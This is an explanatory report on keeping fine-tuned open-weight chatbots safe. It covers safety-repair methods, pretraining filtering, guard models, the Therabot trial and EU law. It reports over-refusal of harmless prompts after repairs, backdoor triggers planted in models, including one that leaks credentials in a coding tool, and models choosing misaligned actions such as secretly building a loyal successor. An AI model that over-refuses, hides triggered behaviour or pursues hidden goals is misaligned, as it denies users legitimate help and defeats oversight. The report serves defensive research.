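A model that refuses 99.1% of harmful requests after unlearning, up from 78.1%, may have learned to recognise more kinds of harm, or it may have learned to refuse almost anything that sounds alarming. *SafeTune*'s average does not distinguish between the two, as Seth and colleagues acknowledge. The library has a separate test with 1,320 harmless prompts that sound alarming, and a developer should look at both results before choosing a repair.

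Han and Takahashi compared their adapter with RESTA and the steering method SafetyLock on the same eight Llama models. The comparison included three sets of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

| Repair | Safety score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 70.0% |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 83.8% |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 68.4% |
| Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 72.1% |

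SafetyLock and RESTA look equally good on safety, but SafetyLock made the models refuse many more harmless prompts, while RESTA slightly reduced such refusals. The adapter achieved greater safety but slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts.

The choice of harmless examples used to calculate the direction also affects how often models refuse harmless prompts. One version of the adapter raised the cyber-safety score of four Qwen models by 26.8 points, but they then refused about 95% of the harmless prompts, up from 74%. The usual adapter had made two models more prone to over-refusal, and using ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples reversed the effect. Over-refusal also increased in versions of a larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, where the adapter raised the safety score by 5.6 points and wrongful refusals by 7.6.

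SPECTRA appears to cause fewer wrongful refusals. When Chhabra and colleagues gave the repaired models 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, wrongful refusals rose by only 0.2 points on average, compared with 15 points for SafeMERGE and 62 and 94 for two steering methods. However, most Alpaca instructions are everyday requests that give a model little reason to refuse. A pharmacist's question about a lethal dose would be a much harder test. The result is good evidence that SPECTRA does not cause blanket refusal, but weaker evidence that repaired models handle borderline questions well.

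Increasing refusals may also fail to fix a specialised chatbot's main problem. The repaired credit-risk assistant refused more general harmful requests than its starting model, but most of its answers to the lending prompts were still biased.

### What a developer who began with a base model can use

A chatbot fine-tuned from a true base model has no earlier refusals to restore. However, if the model's maker also published an instruction-tuned version, the developer can borrow from it. The difference between the two published models can serve as a rough safety vector:

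new weights = tuned base weights + α × (instruction-tuned weights − base weights).

With α = 1, this is the same sum that Wu and colleagues used to transfer medical training to an instruction-tuned model. The result therefore includes every change from the maker's later training, including changes to tone, format and refusal policy. Wu and colleagues did not measure refusals, so the developer has to test for them.

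A developer who doesn't want the maker's policy can create a separate safety vector by training a copy of the model on safety examples, then subtracting its earlier weights from the new ones. *SafeMERGE* (2025) offers some evidence that this doesn't need much data. For Qwen 2, it compared Safe LoRA reference directions built with the base model to ones built with a model trained on 500 safety examples, and most of the resulting projections were identical.

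SPECTRA and the Safety Direction Adapter can take a refusal direction from the maker's instruction-tuned model, but there is little evidence for using them on base models. SPECTRA's tests started from chat models. Han and Takahashi tested eight models, including the original Llama 3.2 1B base model. Before the patch, it scored 17.5 points lower for safety than the instruction-tuned version, but the reported average covers all eight models.

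The more direct choice is to train refusals after the domain training, preferably with LoRA. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that refusal training with LoRA changes the model in directions largely separate from those it already uses, so the model loses little general ability. Training on code or finance with LoRA interfered more. If this holds for a clinic's model, the clinic can add refusals last without the model losing much medical skill.

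Training on a small set of refusals may not be enough to restore a model's safety. Li and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in several models that made them comply with harmful requests, then tried to remove it by training on 50 refusals. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, compliance when the trigger was present fell from 56% to 6%. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model, compliance without the trigger rose from 10% to 100%. The team counted any answer without refusal words as compliance, so some of those answers may have been nonsense, and most developers will not face a planted trigger. Still, a developer who starts from a base model should use a larger and more varied set of safety examples, and check that the model can refuse before relying on a repair designed for models that already could.

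## Safety measures taken before a base model is released

Before publishing a base model's weights, its maker can remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, add text that describes good conduct, and estimate how much harm the model could do if misused. Everyone who later builds a chatbot on the model inherits the results. Few of them could filter the data themselves, because that would require pretraining a model from scratch. Most of the experiments below use true base models, though usually small ones.

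### Missing knowledge and trained refusal

A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens usually keeps what it learned about them in pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, cites the argument that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. If later fine-tuning weakens the wrapper, the model can use those abilities again. A model that never learned the material cannot reveal it, even if it stops refusing.

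A model trained on filtered data may still try to help with a harmful request and get the answer wrong, which would count as a failure in a test of refusals. Filtering also does little to prevent harm that needs no special knowledge, such as a racist insult or a biased loan decision. A developer with a good reason to remove a refusal can train it away fairly easily, but has to teach the model any knowledge it lacks.

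### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed biology text that might help someone make a weapon from the training data.

The full filter first searches the training documents for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it labels dangerous. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

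The team also tried the blocklist alone, which removed 9.4% of documents in the last stage of pretraining, compared with 5.0% when the classifier also checked the flagged documents. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of them, so a developer who skips it to be cautious will probably discard a lot of harmless biology documents.

The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, where random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

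The filtered models did not regain the dangerous knowledge when the team fine-tuned them on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous text. The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times as much as the other protections withstood. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is not much training in absolute terms.

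The WikiText result is good evidence that the effects of filtering would last if, for example, a broadband company fine-tuned the model to make a chatbot. It is weaker evidence for a hospital's chatbot, because fine-tuning the model on infectious disease research might teach it some of what its maker filtered out.

### The cost to specialists

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so their experiment also shows what a legitimate specialist could lose through filtering.

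Token filtering removes individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, so a model can still learn from the rest of a farming article that has one sentence about salmonella. With the strictest version, the largest model tested predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the figure was about one 30th.

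The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in other sciences stayed about the same. A clinic would have little use for such a model unless it could afford to train it in medicine.

The maker can make that teaching require even more text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the pretraining data and also interrupted ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting unwanted text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If a hospital could bring a filtered model up to standard with 100 million tokens, it would need more than 2 billion for this one, which is more text than Soro's developers collected for the whole Tajik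 language. The hospital would need this extra text just as an attacker would.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made protein language models worse at modelling such proteins, without harming their performance on others. This may deter misuse, but a laboratory developing vaccines might need the lost ability.

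Retrieval could give specialists some of the knowledge that filtering removes. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about sensitive biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They suggest that the provider of a closed model could give only trusted users access to a database of such material. An organisation running an open model could connect it to its own documents, but so could someone with bad intentions. Retrieval may work less well after very thorough filtering, since Rathi and Radford's models almost always misused medical terms.

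A developer can still teach a filtered model to refuse questions about the filtered topic. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

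The researchers suspect that the successful model had learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. This helps it refuse a whole subject but not part of one. Their filtered models struggled to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A pharmacy's chatbot has to make a much finer distinction to state a drug's maximum dose but refuse to help a poisoner.

### Teaching safe conduct during pretraining

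Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to influence what a model does with harmful material instead of withholding all of it. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and used automatic classifiers to score web text from 0 (safest) to 5.

Researchers used a language model to rewrite moderately harmful text, adding context and explaining the risks. For example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the racism behind it to a child. The researchers turned the most harmful text into dialogues where an assistant refuses a request, and then into educational articles about why such requests are wrong. They also tried marking harmful passages with a warning tag.

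After pretraining, every model received the same kind of instruction tuning, including examples of refusals. All of them then resisted harmful requests about equally well. Differences appeared only after the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
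| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never seen harmful material and had not learned how to respond to it. The other additions all helped. The tags also allow software to abandon a partly written answer when the model gives a high probability to the tag coming next. A downstream developer gets this extra protection only by running the chatbot with that software.

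These are large gains, but they come from small models and one fine-tuning dataset. The benefit might be smaller for a general-purpose chatbot, because fine-tuning on general instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly often weakens refusals more than fine-tuning on maths problems does. The paper is also inconsistent about over-refusal, reporting a modest increase in its introduction but none in its test with 300 harmless requests.

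O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered variants did not consistently resist deliberate retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents. They think it works less well for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request, because a model can have these without knowing any particular fact. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why removing harmful text succeeded in one project and backfired in the other.

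Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a similar benefit from adding good examples. They asked models with 6.9 billion parameters to choose between two actions for an AI assistant, one of them misaligned, such as secretly building a successor loyal to its own goals. A model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%.

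The benefit persisted through instruction tuning and further harmless training. With a system prompt encouraging good behaviour, the instruction-tuned model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for one pretrained on ordinary text. Average scores on general ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points. However, the test was a simple choice between two written options, and it covered deception and power-seeking by AI systems, not bad medical advice. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment after narrow training on flawed data.

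Developers who start from a published base model could try this method. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding 500 million tokens of artificial documents at the end of pretraining, mixed with an equal amount of earlier data. Soro's continued pretraining used almost twice as much text in total.

Later fine-tuning can easily override such training if even a little of the data contradicts it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained the base version of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for merchant shipping. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship, in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

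The team changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter and repeated the experiment. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A lender could have the same problem if its records include a few decisions that violate the principles its model learned earlier. Asking the chatbot about those principles would not reveal the problem, so the lender would have to test the chatbot's decisions.

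### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried removing dangerous material from the training of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It announced this amid growing fears that autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

Moonshot found that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, though nobody was deliberately teaching it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material in a late stage of pretraining and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

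On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 solved only 33.3%. The open model that anyone can download is therefore far better at hacking than Kimi K3, despite the cuts. Finding out why a program fails is a large part of both repairing and attacking it, so a maker probably cannot remove much more of this skill without also making the model worse at programming.

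The new model builds on K3's original pretraining, so Moonshot did not test the effect of filtering hacking material out of the pretraining data. Moonshot's figures cover only the model as released, and a company that fine-tunes it on code and security reports might accidentally restore some of the lost skill.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid expanding what attackers can do, and that K3.1 Pro still trails the best closed models. It also argues that open models help defenders, for instance by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The cuts make the model somewhat less useful for that. A bank's security team may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw in its own software is serious. If the test scores carried over, the model would produce one for 81 of every 100 flaws, instead of about 90. Hugging Face's investigators likewise needed an open model to contain knowledge of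 exploits as well as comply with their requests.

### Assessing misuse before release

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that current methods for making safeguards tamper-resistant (hard to remove) do not reliably withstand determined retraining. A maker deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore consider what the model could do without its safeguards, especially since the maker cannot recall the weights later.

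Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated the most harm the model might enable in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. They concluded that even in the worst case gpt-oss was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. They also concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, but would not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

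An assessment like this can stop or delay a dangerous release, but it does not make the model safer. It also covers only the most serious kinds of misuse, so a clinic choosing gpt-oss would still have to test the model's medical answers itself.

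## Safeguards and responsibility in the deployed chatbot

A deployed chatbot usually has safeguards outside the model, such as software that checks inputs and outputs, and staff who can take over when something goes wrong. These safeguards do not rely on the model to refuse harmful requests, so they can still work after fine-tuning has made it less likely to refuse. The provider of a closed model usually supplies some of them, but an organisation that runs an open model has to arrange its own.

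### One message through the system

A patient might write to a clinic's chatbot at two in the morning, "I took my evening tablets twice. Maybe it's for the best." The patient may be worried about a dosing mistake or hinting at suicide.

An input filter checks the message before it reaches the chatbot. It may consist of several programs. One could remove personal details such as a patient number, another could detect attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, and a crisis classifier could estimate whether the patient is in danger. The clinic decides how the filter responds to each result. The filter can block a request for malware and return a fixed refusal. Refusing this patient could be disastrous, so the filter should alert a nurse and show the number of a crisis line while the chatbot continues the conversation.

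The software then builds the model's prompt from the clinic's system prompt, any relevant documents, the earlier conversation and the new message. The system prompt might tell the chatbot to ask which tablets the patient took and how many. The model will usually do so, but nothing forces it to, and fine-tuning can make it follow instructions less reliably.

An output filter checks the model's answer, but a filter trained to spot violence and malware will probably let through an unsupported medical claim, such as telling a patient that a double dose is harmless without knowing the drug. The clinic therefore needs a check for such claims as well. Many chatbots show each word as the model writes it, so a patient may read a dangerous sentence before the filter flags it. Holding the answer back until the check is complete adds a short delay, which most clinics could accept.

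The system also logs the message, the answer and the filters' results. It should record the versions of the model, system prompt and filters, because staff may otherwise be unable to reproduce a bad answer after an update. Patients may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, so the clinic has to limit who can read the log and how long it is stored.

Finally, the nurse needs to be able to see the conversation, take it over and contact the patient. An alert is not much use if nobody reads it until morning. If nobody is on duty at night, the chatbot should say so and direct the patient to emergency services.

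Developers do not have to write all of this software themselves. Nvidia, for example, offers NeMo Guardrails to deal with hidden instructions, breaches of compliance rules and attempts to get round content moderation while a chatbot is running.

### How guard models work

Many filters use a guard model, typically a language model fine-tuned on labelled conversations. It receives a list of forbidden categories along with the text to check, and predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe", often followed by the category. The software can also turn the probabilities of the two words into a score,

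score = *p*(unsafe) / ( *p*(unsafe) + *p*(safe) ),

and flag anything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous messages but also flags more harmless ones.

Even an accurate guard raises mostly false alarms when dangerous messages are rare. Suppose a clinic's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 20 are dangerous, and the guard catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 18 dangerous messages and about 200 harmless ones. If the chatbot refuses every flagged message, patients will get no answer to those 200 harmless messages. If a nurse instead spends two minutes on each flagged message, the work will take more than seven hours a day. With a higher threshold, the guard might catch 70% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flag 0.5% of the rest. The nurse would then have about 64 messages to read, but the guard would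 miss six dangerous ones instead of two.

The earlier tests of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard showed that a guard can misclassify answers written in an unfamiliar style, so a clinic should not expect published error rates to hold for its own patients. It can measure its guard's errors by having clinicians label a sample of real messages, including some that the guard passed. Dangerous messages are rare and a random sample may contain almost none, so the clinic should add some written for the test.

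A guard and a model that refuses harmful requests can each catch some of what the other misses. If the model answers 20% of harmful requests and the guard misses 10%, 2% get through, provided their errors are independent. Often they won't be, because a request disguised as fiction may well get past both. If the guard misses half of the harmful requests that the model answers, 10% get through.

Developers can make the mistakes less alike by monitoring the model's activations instead of its words. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) reports that Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, is developing such a monitor with Nvidia to detect harmful intent and behaviour. This approach looks promising for fine-tuned models because Cao and colleagues' probe worked even on models that had largely stopped refusing, so a monitor might catch requests that the chatbot would answer. Building one requires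 access to the activations, which open weights provide and most closed services do not.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States, is a well-documented example of a specialised chatbot working under close supervision. Its developers began work in 2019 and consulted psychologists and psychiatrists throughout. They trained it on expert-written dialogues between therapists and patients, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that more than 90% of an earlier version's responses were consistent with good therapeutic practice, which gave the team confidence to run a trial.

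The results appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The team recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app sent the Therabot group daily prompts to talk to it, and for another four weeks they could use it without prompts.

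When Therabot detected signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. The researchers also reviewed its conversations. According to C4TBH, Dartmouth's centre for technology and behavioural health, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and corrected Therabot 13 times for inappropriate responses, such as giving medical advice.

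The table shows the average change in symptoms after eight weeks, as given in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Condition and questionnaire | Therabot | Waiting list | Reported effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −7.93 | −4.22 | 0.90 |
| Anxiety (GAD-Q-IV) | −3.18 | −1.11 | 0.79 |
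| Eating disorder risk (Weight Concerns Scale) | −10.23 | −3.70 | 0.63 |

An effect size expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The reported figures may slightly overstate Therabot's effect. For depression, the average change differed by 3.71 points between the groups, and the standard deviation of those changes was about 5.96, which gives an effect size of only 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.54 for anxiety and 0.44 for eating disorder risk. The team presumably used a statistical model that scales the difference differently. The benefit was worthwhile by either measure.

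Dartmouth's announcement led with a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms. That figure compares the Therabot group's symptoms before and after treatment, and people on the waiting list improved more than half as much without Therabot. Many people join a trial when they feel at their worst and would have recovered somewhat anyway.

Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average over the trial. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. Use rose at times when people tend to feel unwell, such as the middle of the night. Around-the-clock access is one of the chatbot's main attractions, but it also means some emergencies will arise when few staff are awake.

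### What the trial can tell a developer

The trial is good evidence that Therabot, with its crisis button and attentive staff, helped people more than a waiting list did. It is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning made the chatbot better or safer than a general assistant. The people on the waiting list had no chatbot, so the benefit could have come from the expert dialogues, the daily prompts, or simply having a chatbot to talk to. Participants may also have reported fewer symptoms because they knew they were receiving a new treatment.

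The evidence about Therabot's starting model is thin too. OwnYourAI lists Falcon-7B and LLaMA-2-70B, fine-tuned with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights with fewer bits. Dartmouth's announcement describes the training dialogues but does not name a model. Falcon and Llama 2 both came in base and chat versions, and OwnYourAI does not make clear which model answered the participants, so Therabot should not count as evidence for starting from a base model. Both families also date from 2023, and general assistants have improved a lot since then.

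C4TBH recommends that later trials use an active control, where the comparison group also receives some treatment. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers could give one group Therabot and another the same starting model with a careful system prompt. A third group could use a current general assistant. All three groups would need the same daily prompts, crisis button and staff. Such a trial would need to be much larger, because two decent chatbots will probably differ less in their effects than a chatbot and a waiting list. Detecting an effect size of 0.2 with the usual 80% chance takes about 390 people in each group, and Therabot's 106 users were spread across three conditions.

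The staff's workload is another reason not to assume that the results would carry over to a public service. About 100 participants sent Therabot an average of 260 messages each, roughly 26,000 in all, so staff stepped in about once every 900 messages. Even at that low rate, if 100,000 people used the service in the same way, staff would have to step in about 470 times a day, and they would have to read or filter tens of millions of messages to know when. Public users might also be at greater risk than people who had passed a trial's screening.

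Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the study's first author, said after the trial that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. He also said that a study team must be able to intervene at once if a patient is in danger or the chatbot responds badly. A company that copies Therabot's training but not its staffing could not honestly cite the trial as evidence that its own product is safe.

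### What an organisation takes on with open weights

Microsoft and Nvidia published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise* in October 2026. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, presented it as a shared classification of risks with matching evaluations and controls. It groups 30 specific risks into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias. Scale AI trained Nvidia's Nemotron models to reduce risks in four areas of the classification.

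The two companies argue that open and closed models share many of the same risks, and that the danger depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Open and closed models differ in who provides those safeguards. Markovic (2026) explains in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that closed models frequently come with guardrails and security monitoring, while open ones often come as bare files. According to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, an organisation that runs its own model has to control access, maintain the equipment, monitor use, filter inappropriate content, fix vulnerabilities and comply with privacy and breach-notification law. A hospital may already have people who do most of this for its other software, but a charity with one part-time technician does not, so a closed service could well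 be safer for the charity, even if the open model refuses more harmful requests.

Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking where a model came from before testing what it does. Somebody may have altered an open model between its release and its download, and the usual check is a cryptographic signature. The publisher runs the file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the file is the one the publisher signed. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a developer who fine-tunes the model needs to sign the new version. If a model has no signature, the companies recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

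Behavioural tests can miss tampering, because somebody can train a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid such a backdoor in a small open model, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials after the trigger appeared. A clinic could test a tampered medical chatbot with thousands of questions and never use the trigger phrase. The clinic can limit the damage by giving the chatbot access only to the records needed for the current conversation.

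A signature proves who published a file, but not that the publisher did a good job. A clinic that downloads a signed medical model still needs to run the before-and-after tests described earlier, because the developer may have been careless.

On 1 December 2026 Nvidia followed the guidance with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding a model's weaknesses, training it to reduce them and testing it again. IT之家 reports that the networking company Cisco contributed models and tools for code security, personal data, provenance and content safety. Nvidia and Microsoft both profit when businesses run AI, so they have a reason to present the risks as manageable. Their advice is voluntary, but organisations also have legal duties, which depend on where they operate. The European Union has the most detailed rules on who is responsible for a modified model.

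### When a modifier becomes a model provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as Google, which provides Gemma. A company that fine-tunes Gemma could become the provider of a new model, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases, when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

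Most fine-tuning comes nowhere near that. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, so for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens,

original training ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

A third of this is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning every weight on 10 million tokens takes

fine-tuning ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations,

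which is 500,000 times below the threshold. Even GatorTronLlama's continued pretraining on 282 billion tokens, an unusually large project, would reach only about 6% of it. A developer would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to cross the line.

Some developers don't publish how much computation they used. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for a model that poses systemic risk. The lower figure is about a seventh of the threshold in the example above, and GatorTronLlama would reach about 40% of it. A developer planning heavy continued pretraining therefore has a legal as well as a scientific reason to choose a well-documented starting model.

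The threshold does not apply to the original maker. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that anything the maker later does to its model, including fine-tuning, is part of that model's life cycle. If a downstream company crosses the threshold, its duties as a provider cover only its modification.

Computation is a convenient measure but a poor guide to safety, since even a short fine-tuning run on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could perhaps argue that a small but dangerous modification meets that test. But weakened refusals are very unlikely to make an ordinary clinic or broadband company a model provider.

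### Duties that depend on the use

A developer far below the threshold can still have serious obligations, because the AI Act also regulates finished AI systems based on what people use them for. According to PPC Land's *eu clarifies ai model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, when one company makes a model and another builds it into a product for the EU market, the first keeps the obligations for the model and the second takes on those for the system.

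A system that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy generally counts as high-risk under the Act, however little training went into it. Its provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer, has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. A bank that buys a lending assistant from a start-up is normally only the deployer. If it fine-tunes an open model itself and puts the assistant into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. The provider and deployer of a chatbot that helps broadband customers restart their routers would normally have none of these duties, even if it were built on the same model. A medical chatbot may also fall under the separate rules for medical devices.

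Human oversight can easily become a formality. A loan officer who reviews 100 of the assistant's recommendations a day has a few minutes for each. The officer might notice an openly biased justification, but could not tell from one file that the assistant recommends rejecting women more often than men with the same finances. The bank has to compare decisions across its whole log to find that pattern, and somebody there needs the authority to switch the assistant off.
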